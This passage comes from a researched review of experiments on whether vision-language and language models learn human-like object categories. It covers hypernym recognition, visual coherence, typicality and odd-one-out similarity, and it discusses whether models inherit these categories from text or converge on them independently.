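The model's link between "crow" and "bird" must have come from the text Qwen3 was trained on. Xu and colleagues first tested the two smaller backbones with text-only questions about whether one thing is a type of another, and the backbones scored 78.5 and 88.5. The researchers also trained VLMs whose backbones had random weights instead of Qwen3's learned ones. These VLMs learned the narrow categories, and any hypernyms that came with pictures, about as well as the others. But when no hypernym came with a picture, they scored close to chance on hypernyms.

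A random backbone starts without any English, so it can learn what "bird" refers to only if the training shows it. Its failure in this control confirms that the answer did not leak in through the encoder or the wording of the questions, but it does not show that text created the grouping of the pictures.

### Calling a kayak a crow

The word-use view can explain these results if the model internally labels the picture "crow" and then applies what it learned about crows from text. In that case, what the crows look like shouldn't matter, and a model that had learned to call kayaks "crows" should also classify pictures of kayaks as containing birds.

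Xu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels in two ways. One shuffle was across categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. The other was within categories, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles. Both shuffles left the language backbone unchanged and gave each name its own consistent set of pictures, but only the shuffle within categories kept the pictures paired with bird names similar to one another.

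The researchers measured this likeness as visual coherence, which for a category c is

coherence(c) = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of pictures i and j in c,

where v is a picture's DINOv2 vector and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The results below are for the larger backbone, with no hypernym labels in training:

| Labels in training | Average coherence | Macro F1 for hypernyms |
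|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 0.27 | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 0.12 | 50.0 |
| (Always giving the more common answer) | | 39.2 |

After the shuffle across categories, the model did about as well as a coin flip. The smaller Qwen3 models and two models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family showed the same pattern.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the word-use view, in which the model applies a rule about words whatever the picture shows. One possible explanation is that the projector must learn a single mapping from picture vectors to the backbone's vectors. If all bird pictures lie close together, the projector can map the whole region to a place that suits "crow", "parrot" and "cardinal", and probably "bird" too. If the pictures are scattered among kayaks and hummus, the projector may learn just enough to confirm each name separately.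 Xu and colleagues did not examine the mechanism, so a more elaborate word-use account could still be correct, but it would have to include the claim that silent naming works only when the pictures under a hypernym look alike.

Coherence also mattered when the labels were correct, as the VLM recognized hypernyms more easily when their members looked more alike (p < 0.01). The backbone's text-only score for a hypernym made no detectable difference (p = 0.96). Text may have mattered less here partly because the backbones already knew the hypernyms fairly well.

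A smaller experiment is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues swapped whole categories, so that bird names went with pictures of school supplies and the reverse. Each group of pictures stayed coherent but had the wrong kind of name. The models scored 51.5 with the swap and 57.5 without it, which was not a significant difference. They describe both scores as above a chance level of 34.7, but a model would get roughly 34.7 by always giving the same answer on a fairly balanced test, where random guessing would score about 50. Compared with 50, the swapped model's score suggests it had learned little or nothing about the hypernyms.

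The main experiment supports parts of both the inheritance and convergence views. Qwen3 learned from text that crows and parrots are both called "birds". An encoder trained without captions grouped pictures in a way that fit that name, and the name did not carry over without this grouping. The experiment doesn't show whether different text would have produced different categories, because Xu and colleagues never changed Qwen3's training text.

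They also point out that their models answered simple questions instead of learning from captions, as ordinary VLMs do, and that they tested only fairly small models, and only in English. They caution that their measure of coherence covers only appearance. People's categories also hold together because of what people know, such as what a tool is for.

### What visual training adds to a language model

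In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, each a language model and the VLM built from it, to see what training on images had changed. The VLMs included Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, the two models in the naming study by Sawyer and colleagues.

All the tests used text alone, so that both models in a pair could take them. The researchers built the first, TaxonomiGQA, from GQA, an existing dataset that lists the objects in photographs and their properties. They turned each list into a written description of the scene and replaced object names in questions with hypernyms, so "Are there any dogs?" might become a question about canines, mammals or animals. With each question, they included four more about things absent from the scene, such as fruit. A model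 got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 attempts on average. There were 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

The VLM did better than its language model in six of the seven pairs, even though the test had no pictures. Some of the VLMs had trained on GQA, so Qin and colleagues checked whether they had memorized the answers. Without the scene descriptions, the VLMs' accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 89% to between 49% and 60% (guessing gives 50%).

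The second test, TAXOMPS, used direct questions about the hierarchy, such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" It had 276 true pairs, each with four false ones. Most language models did well, and their VLMs did about equally well, except for one pair of Llama models. Visual training had apparently improved performance on a task that requires knowledge of hypernyms without adding much to that knowledge.

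Qin and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside the models. They transformed the vectors each model uses to choose its next word with a method that brings out hierarchical relations. They then computed the similarity of every pair of words in the language model and in the VLM, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlations ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Visual training did not bring the models closer to WordNet either, since similarities in both the language models and the VLMs had correlations of about 0.4 with distances in that hierarchy.

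The differences appeared when the models processed whole questions. In the pair built on Qwen2.5, Qin and colleagues compared the vector for "dog" in a scene description with the vector for "mammal" in the question. In most layers, the similarity between the two predicted whether the VLM would answer correctly better than it predicted whether the language model would. The VLM's vectors for whole questions also separated hypernyms from unrelated words more clearly than the language model's did. The researchers conclude that visual training helps a model use the category knowledge it already has.

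The direct questions support this conclusion better than the correlations of 0.95 or more do. The correlations are based on the vectors of single words, which may change little in any later training, and some developers freeze the backbone altogether. Instruction training could also explain the VLMs' advantage. Molmo had one of the clearest advantages, and it had been through instruction training while its partner, the plain version of Qwen2, had not. VLMs also practice answering short questions about scenes, which could help them with written scenes even if the pictures taught them nothing about categories.

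Qin and colleagues looked for a specific contribution from vision. The Qwen2.5 VLM was more accurate on hypernyms whose members look alike, and the relationship was weaker and not significant for its language model. The slopes were 0.52 for the VLM and 0.23 for the language model, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17. But if the estimates were independent, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 standard errors, too small to show that appearance matters more for the VLM. The researchers say their analyses don't establish causes.

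The advantage extends beyond one dataset. In the published version of the study, Qin and colleagues also told models that a category had an invented property, such as being "daxable", and tested whether the models applied it to the category's members. VLMs did substantially better than their language models in five of the seven pairs. This task involves inference from a category, which is harder to explain on the word-use view than naming is, although a model could still do it using only relations among words.

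Visual training may change other kinds of word knowledge. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared how Llama language models and the VLMs built from them rate the concreteness of words. The VLMs' ratings were closer to people's. This doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues, since a model can learn that "dog" is more concrete than "justice" without changing how it categorizes dogs.

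### When the model sees the species but not the family

Tests with pictures also suggest that VLMs contain more category knowledge than they use. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) used about a million four-choice questions about pictures of animals, plants, food and artifacts, at every level of a hierarchy. For a picture of a clownfish, a model might have to identify the species, then the kind of fish, and then say whether the animal is a vertebrate. The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly at every level for the same picture.

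Models often got the narrow name right but a wider one wrong. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model identified 55% of plants at the narrowest level but only 33% correctly at every level. When Tan and colleagues replaced the pictures with the names of the things pictured, the language backbones made many of the same kinds of mistakes. For four open models, consistency with text and with pictures had correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, although each correlation rests on only a few hierarchies.

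The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the visual vectors inside a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model. These did better than the full model on birds and plants, at the narrowest level and across the hierarchy. Tan and colleagues infer that the language backbone is the weak point, and that it lacks knowledge of the hierarchies. But classifiers trained on the backbone's own vectors for plant names recovered the hierarchy almost perfectly, so the backbone apparently held much of the information in a form the model couldn't use in its answers. Classifiers learn from labeled examples, though, so their success shows only that the distinctions can be learned from the vectors.

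Extra training on pictures of plants raised consistency by about 12 percentage points on the plant pictures and about 21 on the equivalent text questions. Training a model on pictures can evidently improve its answers to text questions, as Qin and colleagues also found. Unlike the open models, GPT-4o was probably not held back by its language model, since it was consistent for 99% of the bird questions in text but only 82% with pictures.

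These hierarchies include scientific ranks such as order and genus, which few people use when they name a bird, so low scores on them don't show that a model lacks everyday categories. The classifiers' results also don't show what an encoder can learn without language, because the encoders in most such VLMs were trained with text.

### The same images with and without captions

To isolate the effect of captions on an encoder, researchers need to train two encoders on the same images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, did this with 10 million captioned images. They trained one encoder by CLIP's method, using the captions, and another by DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, using only the images. The networks had the same design and went through the data the same number of times. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its vectors:

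| Pictures to classify | With captions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made almost no difference on the broad mixture in ImageNet, but they made a large difference for cars and birds. CLIP's training would lead us to expect this if captions often name the model of a car. Flowers are an exception, perhaps because many kinds are easy to tell apart by color and shape. Captions may therefore matter most for subordinate categories that differ in small details.

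Liu and colleagues also looked at pairs of images that one encoder treated as similar and the other did not. The caption-trained encoder tended to group images that showed the same type of object or the same written words, while the image-only encoder tended to group images with similar colors or styles. So two encoders may group images differently even when they learn from the same pictures and can support equally accurate classifiers. This is a problem for a strong form of the convergence view, in which the structure of the images alone determines the categories.

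Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of caption-trained and image-only encoders in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, using 2 billion web images and encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected each encoder to the same language model and tested the resulting VLMs on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The caption-trained encoders mostly stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while the image-only ones kept improving and had a higher average score from 5 billion. This shows that an encoder doesn't need captions to give a VLM useful information. But these VLMs still had a language backbone and further training on questions and answers, either of which could have supplied human categories.

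*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the similarities among objects in various networks with those in human judgments. CLIP models gave the best match for individual objects. Networks trained only on images did not match people at that level, but they modestly recovered people's broad categories. CLIP's advantage could come partly from the amount of its training data, since Liu and colleagues point out that CLIP models often train on up to 100 times as many images as image-only models.

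In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, Durovic, Mur and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly people decided whether a word such as "cooking" matched a briefly shown picture. In CLIP, the distance between a picture and the average picture of its action helped predict these times. Two smaller networks trained on the same 15 million images, one with captions and one without, also predicted the times, but less well than a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This suggests that the amount of training matters, but also that a network trained without captions can partly predict how people respond to pictures of actions.

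### Changing the labels and keeping the pictures

An earlier, small-scale experiment applied the strict test of inheritance by changing the labels that image classifiers learned from. In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained networks on pictures from 30 basic categories, such as dog, banana and van, which belong to 10 superordinate categories. Some networks learned only the basic labels, some learned only the superordinate labels, and others learned both, one level after the other.

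The networks that learned superordinate labels first and basic labels second best predicted people's similarity judgments. Because the pictures and network design were the same, the labels must have caused the difference. This is direct evidence that human labels can influence how a network groups things, not only the words it produces. But these were small classifiers trained on one label per picture, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a VLM.

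The network that had learned only superordinate labels, such as "mammal" for dogs, still kept much of what distinguishes dogs from other mammals. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this network's vectors, and it identified the basic category correctly 80% of the time, compared with 87% for the network that had learned the basic labels.

Ahn and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared training on basic and subordinate labels. Training on basic labels, either alone or after subordinate ones, brought the networks' similarities between images closer to those people perceive. The networks also generalized more as people do, extending a name from a few subordinate examples to the whole basic category. If captions affect a VLM's encoder in the same way, their frequent use of "dog" could change which pictures the encoder represents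 as similar.

### Human influence on an encoder trained without captions

Evidence from image-only encoders supports the convergence view only if the encoders did not get human categories by another route. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabeled images still carry a kind of human supervision. Photographers usually put one object in the middle of the frame, and dataset makers tend to keep such pictures. DINO depends on this because it trains a model to match different crops of a picture, which makes sense if both crops show parts of one dog but much less sense if one shows a dog and the other a parked car. Lao reports that DINO-family models became less accurate on ImageNet when their training data included more pictures not centered on an object.

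People's choices may therefore help teach an encoder to treat a whole dog as a unit, rather than its head or the street around it. They are less likely to teach it that spaniels and terriers belong together, since photographers center both in the frame. Lao also notes that some useful structure in images comes from geometry and motion, not from people's choices.

Written words inside pictures are a more direct route. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that encoders produced for words printed on background pictures. For each of 384 common nouns, they found the ten other nouns with the most similar vectors and counted how many belonged to the same category, such as animals or food. The share was 31% for the largest version of DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2), 30% for a CLIP model and 18% for an untrained network.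 A much smaller DINOv3 model also linked printed words to the things they name. For more than half of 200 object names, the vector for the printed word was closer to pictures of that object than to pictures of any of 999 other kinds.

DINOv3 shows that an encoder can learn something about human language without captions or labels. It was trained mainly on images from public Instagram posts. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up meanings from words that appear in pictures beside related objects or other words, but they do not establish the source.

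This does not seem to undermine the experiment by Xu and colleagues. They used the large version of DINOv2, which scored 17% on the same test, about as much as the untrained network, and also failed to link printed names to pictures of the objects. But if researchers repeated the experiment with a large DINOv3 encoder, they could no longer assume that only the backbone had learned from language.

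### Knowing hypernyms and preferring "dog"

None of the VLM experiments in this section tested whether a model prefers the basic level. In Xu and colleagues' questions, "yes" is the right answer for a crow whether the question is about crows, birds or animals. A model could answer every question correctly and still use any of the three names when asked what is in the picture. TaxonomiGQA and TAXOMPS likewise test whether a model accepts a broader name, not whether it would choose that name.

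The categories in these tests don't correspond neatly to the basic and superordinate levels either. The 53 hypernyms include both "bird", which was basic for the students Rosch and colleagues tested, and "vehicle", which was superordinate. Xu and colleagues found that VLMs recognized the widest hypernyms less well than narrower ones, but this is weak evidence of an advantage for middle levels because only three hypernyms were at the widest level. They also suggest that text may rarely mention narrow categories as members of such wide ones, which would make the connection harder to learn.

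Visual coherence alone can't explain a model's preference for "dog" over "spaniel". Pictures of spaniels are generally more alike than pictures of dogs, so a model that favored the most coherent category would output "spaniel". Some other factor would have to explain the preference for "dog", such as the usefulness of a wider category or the frequency of the word in captions.

The tests narrow down the explanations for what Sawyer and colleagues observed. Molmo and Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct both did well on direct questions about hypernyms, so when they call a spaniel a dog rather than an animal, it is probably not because they don't know that dogs are animals. To find out why they use the narrower word, researchers would have to vary how often each name accompanies the same pictures in training and then see which name the model uses.

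## Do models share the inner structure of human categories?

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. A model may classify both as birds without scoring the robin higher, so its categories may be structured differently from a person's even if the two agree on which things are birds.

A model could match human category boundaries perfectly without matching human judgments of typicality. Suppose it places the vectors of all birds on one circle and those of all fruit on another circle far away. A program could sort birds from fruit without a mistake, but every bird would be equally far from the center of its category, so those distances wouldn't show that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

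### Boundaries and typicality in word vectors

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of match in more than 40 language models. They used three classic sets of human ratings, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

To compare boundaries, they ran a clustering program on each model's vectors for the items. The program forms groups in which each vector is close to the group's average, and the researchers asked for as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored the agreement between the two groupings with a measure called adjusted mutual information:

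AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

Here I is how much information an item's group in one system gives about its group in the other, and E is the average value of I for random groups of the same sizes. H is the average amount of information in the two groupings, and I equals H only if the groupings are identical. A score of 0 therefore means the groupings agree as much as expected by chance, and 1 means they are identical.

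The models averaged about 0.45 with the vectors from their input layer, which don't depend on context, and about 0.55 with those from each model's best layer. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec came close to recent models. A model evidently doesn't need great size or pictures to recover roughly where people draw the boundaries.

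For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between an item's vector and the vector of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared these values with people's ratings by Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones about 0. Most models scored below 0.2. BERT did better, at 0.38, while most models trained to predict the next word stayed below 0.15 with input-layer vectors. The layers that best separated the categories matched typicality even less well. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but largely miss their inner structure.

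Disagreement among people can't explain scores this low, since even Uyeda and Mandler's bird ratings correlated at 0.71 with Rosch's. But the cosine between two word vectors may be a poor measure of typicality. On Rosch and Mervis's account, a robin is typical because it resembles other birds, whereas the cosine compares "robin" with the word "bird". Writers use "bird" in phrases like "bird feeder" and "bird flu", and they may mention that a penguin is a bird more often than that a robin is. A measure closer to the theory would compare each item with the average of the other members of its category.

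Next-word training also doesn't directly train a model to make the cosine between two input vectors meaningful, as long as later layers can use the vectors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors from later layers did no better.

Other ways of extracting vectors reveal more of a category's inner structure. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, a few dozen descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description, and recorded the vector it formed just before producing the word. They used these vectors to predict human ratings of category members on scales such as the speed or size of animals. The correlation with the human ratings was above 0.5 in 48 of 52 cases, with a median of 0.82. These scales measure properties other than typicality, but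 they also order the members within a category. Shani and colleagues tested Llama models too, so their low scores may partly reflect which vectors they used.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more efficiently than people do, but lose meaning in doing so. Their score adds the complexity of a grouping to the average squared distance between items and the center of their group, and the models' groups scored better than human categories at every number of groups tested. However, this comparison favors the models, because the distances are between the model's own vectors and the clustering program forms groups that make those distances small. Zaslavsky and colleagues, who based their measure on human judgments of similarity, found that human naming systems are close to the most efficient possible.

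### Asking models for judgments

Earlier researchers tested models' predictions rather than their vectors. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave models sentences such as "A robin is a" and measured the probability of "bird" as the next word. Across 565 items in ten categories, these probabilities correlated with Rosch's typicality ratings at 0.24 to 0.41. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words did worst but nearly equaled some of the smaller neural networks, so part of the match may come from memorized phrases.

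Misra and colleagues also tested whether models generalize more readily from typical members of a category, as people do in the example of robins and potassium. A model with human-like categories should assign a higher probability to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax" than after "Penguins can dax". The models' match to this pattern was also modest. Because models tend to repeat an invented phrase whatever the category, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the property for an unrelated category, such as fruit. This tendency to repeat, together with sensitivity to the words of the first sentence regardless of their order, accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores, and the researchers corrected for both.

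In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) repeated the first test with 50 variants of each model. They made each variant by switching off a different random selection of about a tenth of the network's units. They took the model to be uncertain if its variants gave very different probabilities for "bird", and measured this uncertainty as the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their mean.

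BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in hidden words, became less certain as items became less typical, as people do. Models trained to predict the next word became less certain as items became more typical. They generally gave typical items a higher probability of belonging to the category, but that probability varied more between variants of the models. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people seldom write anything as obvious as "a sparrow is a bird", though they could not check this in GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI had not released. If they are right, people write least about the category facts they are surest of. A next-word model's uncertainty about whether a robin is a bird would then reflect how rarely people write it, and would be poor evidence about the model's category of birds.

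Word frequency doesn't seem to explain typicality either. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between people's typicality ratings and how often the item names appear in BERT's training text. For example, people write about chickens a great deal but rate them as rather poor examples of birds.

Researchers have found closer agreement when they ask newer models for a rating. Pedrotti and colleagues cite an experiment by Heyman and Heyman in which the agreement for ChatGPT's typicality ratings reached 0.60 to 0.64, comparable to that for human participants, although a model may have memorized published ratings. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colors, sounds and other stimuli are. The answers reproduced the color wheel and the spiral that represents how people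 relate musical pitches.

In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) had models rate pairs of everyday objects from 0 to 100, as people had done. GPT-4o's ratings were the closest to the human average, and they were closer when it used text than when it used images. No model reproduced how much people's ratings vary, and each agreed only moderately with any one person. A high correlation with the average may therefore hide that the model's ratings don't closely match any individual's.

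Getting a better match by asking a model questions also doesn't show that its answers are the true measure of its categories. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared two maps of the similarities among 30 items, one based on lists of features and the other on judgments about sets of three. The two maps agreed for people but not for the language models of the time. If that still holds, findings about a model's categories depend partly on the task used to measure them.

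### Images and narrower categories

Typicality might depend on things that text leaves out, such as what a robin looks like. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) compared language models and vision models with human typicality ratings in 27 categories. The language models matched the ratings better than the vision models did, but combined predictions from one model of each kind matched them better than either model alone. Images apparently add something that text lacks. The language models' advantage is harder to interpret, because people in such studies usually rate words rather than pictures.

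Most of these tests concern wide categories such as birds or furniture, but Pedrotti and colleagues studied the internal structure of basic-level ones. They asked Italian speakers to list kinds of each thing, and kept the 1,696 subordinate names that at least a tenth of the people asked about that thing had produced. Language models and VLMs then listed kinds of the same things. The models matched people poorly on this test and on two others, one of which measured typicality. But the same categories were harder for both, and people and models named kinds of food more easily than kinds of plants.

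Many of the models' answers did not occur even once in a large collection of Italian web text. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 82% of its answers attested, compared with 57% and 69% for the two VLMs. Llama gave the Italian term for a five-armed candelabrum, then listed others, including one with thirteen arms. It seems to have extended a pattern of words without having learned which kinds exist, as the word-use view would predict. But the criterion is strict. Pedrotti and colleagues reject *abete rosso di California*, for example, which closely resembles the name of a real tree, the California red fir.

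### Odd-one-out judgments

Ratings and sentence completions name the category, so a model might answer from its knowledge of the word. In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three items, with no category named, and picks the one least similar to the other two. The third item also changes the basis of comparison. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as foods when the third item is a table. If the third item is wine, milk may go with the wine instead. With enough sets of three, researchers can work out what makes things seem alike to the person or model.

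They do this by giving each object a list of weights on a number of dimensions. The weights can't be negative, so each one works as an amount, such as how food-like a thing is. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair among i, j and k is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)],

where xᵢ·xⱼ multiplies the two objects' weights on each dimension and adds up the results. A program starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the actual answers as probable as possible. It also pays a penalty for every weight above zero, so most weights shrink to nothing and each object keeps only a few. The program doesn't know what the dimensions mean. People name them afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights.

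Suppose there are three dimensions, for food, drink and furniture, and that a tomato has the weights (2, 0, 0), milk (1, 2, 0), wine (0.5, 2, 0) and a table (0, 0, 2). The formula gives these probabilities:

| Three items | Most similar pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato, milk, table | Tomato and milk | 79% |
| Tomato, milk, wine | Milk and wine | 90% |
| Tomato, milk, wine | Tomato and milk | 7% |

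The weights are also graded, so they describe a category's inner structure as well as its boundary. In this example, a tomato is more food-like than milk.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used the method on 1,854 objects from THINGS. These objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three, and 12,340 people had together judged about 4.7 million of them. The researchers gave the same sets to ChatGPT-3.5, which read a name and a description of each object, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a VLM, which saw pictures. They then extracted 66 dimensions from each model's answers, to match the number that earlier researchers had found in people's answers.

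| | People | Gemini (pictures) | ChatGPT-3.5 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 wide categories, using the dimensions | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Dimensions per object that nearly suffice to predict the answers | 7 to 13 | 2 to 10 | 3 to 8 |

People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. People also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things. The models had no dimensions for specific colors, so they missed part of what people notice about how things look, although Gemini had some dimensions for shape and texture. The models tended to divide things more finely by kind, separating some foods that people group together. They had separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and headwear, and ChatGPT-3.5 distinguished wild animals from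 livestock.

Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they required a correlation of only 0.2. At that level, one dimension accounts for just 4% of the variation in the other. The descriptions may also have helped ChatGPT-3.5. They came from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, where a definition usually begins with a wider category, so the model may often have been given an object's category, such as bird or vehicle, before it compared any objects.

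The experiment also bears on the doubts about vectors. For 48 objects, the researchers compared human similarities with those from two smaller models, measured from both the models' answers and their vectors. For Qwen2-VL, a VLM, the correlation with human similarities was 0.70 using its answers but only 0.42 using its vectors. However, those vectors came from its image encoder, so they left out whatever the language backbone adds. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.49, so asking a model is evidently not always better than measuring its vectors.

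A model trained only on text can partly predict human choices. In the experiment by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the vectors from Llama 3 predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices. Guessing would get 33.3%, and because people often disagree, no method could be expected to do better than about 67.7%. Llama covered a little over half the distance from guessing to that ceiling, while FastText, a simple method for turning words into vectors, covered less than a third. Llama did worst where people had relied on color or texture. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025) compared about 4,400 word meanings, and its main result, stated in the title, fits this pattern.

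Models can learn the missing part. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a vision model trained directly on human odd-one-out choices. It predicted 61.7% of new choices, against a ceiling of 66.7%. Models with ordinary training became much more human-like after learning from this one, so their ordinary training had left out much of what people's judgments contain.

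### Text, images, size or instruction tuning

With enough models, researchers can ask which features of their design go with a human-like structure. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 similarity judgments from each of 77 open models, on 128 objects from THINGS. The models read only names, in questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" From the answers, the researchers computed a vector for each object. They then rotated, shifted and scaled each model's set of vectors to fit the human set as closely as possible, and calculated

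R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total variation in the human vectors).

A perfect match gives 1. The table lists how several ingredients were related to this score, first alone and then in an analysis that included all of them:

| Ingredient | Alone | With the others included |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Closer match | Closer match, the strongest predictor |
| Length of the model's internal vectors | Closer match (r = 0.54) | Closer match |
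| Number of parameters | Closer match (r = 0.45) | No significant relation |
| Amount of training data | Closer match (r = 0.33) | No significant relation |
| Training on images | No significant relation | Slightly worse match |

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which models learn to follow requests, mattered most, both here and in a repeat with 213 words for emotions. If human categories do enter at this stage, that would fit Sawyer and colleagues' suggestion that people who judge a model's answers pass on their own preferences. But a simpler explanation may be that a model without instruction tuning sometimes misunderstands the question and answers at random, which would blur its vectors even if it had the same categories. Consistent with this, models that did well on a separate test of following instructions tended to match people better (r = 0.68).

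A few developers have released versions of the same model from before and after each stage of post-training. The models' match with people improved after training on sample answers and after training on preferences between answers, and improved less after training on problems with checkable solutions. Comparing these versions gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models, because the versions differ in fewer ways. But the improvement could still reflect either a change in the model's categories or a better grasp of the question.

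The study gives only weak evidence that training on images makes a VLM's categories less human. The coefficient for image training was −0.102 with a standard error of 0.052, which is barely significant, and Studdiford and colleagues caution that few of their models had trained on images. The test also used only names, while most of the human judgments in the comparison were about pictures. Image training might well help a model compare pictures without changing how it compares words.

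General ability is not enough to ensure a close match with people either. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests, while FastText, a tiny model by comparison, did notably well. FastText's success suggests that simple patterns of word use capture much of the similarity among everyday objects, though it did much less well in Xu and Zhang's test on individual choices.

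These results don't measure the effect of human text itself, because all 77 models learned from text and there were none without it for comparison. Developers also disclose too little about that text for the researchers to test which kinds matter. Studdiford and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and propose training new models that differ in one factor at a time.

### One match, several possible sources

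Typicality could also arise in a network that never encounters human language. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyzes networks that learn which properties go with which items. Imagine a table with a row for each property and a column for each item, such as whether a canary can fly. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into a series of distinctions, such as animals against plants and then birds against fish:

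Σ = U S Vᵀ.

Each column of V corresponds to one distinction and gives every item a position on it. The paper defines this position as the item's typicality for that distinction, and proves that the item's position in the trained network's internal representation is proportional to it. A robin shares many properties with other birds, so it is far toward the bird end, while a penguin is closer to the middle. This measure is close to Rosch and Mervis's sum of shared attributes, except that the weights come from what the network learned.

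A convergence theorist can explain, without mentioning text, why a model ranks robins above penguins as examples of birds. An inheritance theorist can point out that people also write as if robins were the standard bird, and a model would learn this from their writing. On the word-use view, the ranking requires only that "robin" and "bird" appear in the right sentences. All three views predict that a model's rankings will correlate positively with human ratings, and a rise in that correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 would not favor any of them.

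The mismatches are slightly more informative. People rely on color when they judge which objects go together, but models trained only on text mostly don't, so ordinary text training does not pass on the whole structure of human categories. Gemini also lacked the color dimensions even though it was given pictures of the objects, so seeing the same objects as people was evidently not enough to make it compare them the same way.

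## Do models reproduce the categories of a particular language?

A category that exists in only some languages would be more informative than a ranking of robins above penguins, because all three views predict that ranking. English speakers call both a clear sky and a navy uniform "blue", while Russian speakers use separate everyday words, *goluboy* for light blue and *siniy* for dark blue. The colors are the same for everyone, so a model that divided blue where Russian speakers do would probably have learned the boundary from Russian text.

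### Why a shared quirk suggests copying

If the basic level is useful, as category utility suggests, a model could arrive at it without copying anyone. An arbitrary feature shared with human categories would be stronger evidence of inheritance. Scholars who trace how old manuscripts descend from one another pay most attention to shared mistakes for the same reason. Two scribes can get the correct text from different sources, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently.

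The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding E favors one view over another:

P(E | inheritance) / P(E | convergence).

Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative, and the last column assumes even odds at the start:

| Finding | Probability under inheritance | Probability under convergence | Ratio | New probability of inheritance |
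|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference for basic-level names | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A boundary found in one language only | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| No such boundary | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 30% |

A model's preference for basic-level categories is almost no evidence either way, but reproducing a category boundary found in only one language favors inheritance by a factor of twelve. Failing to reproduce that boundary is weaker evidence against inheritance, because the model may have had too little text in that language to learn it.

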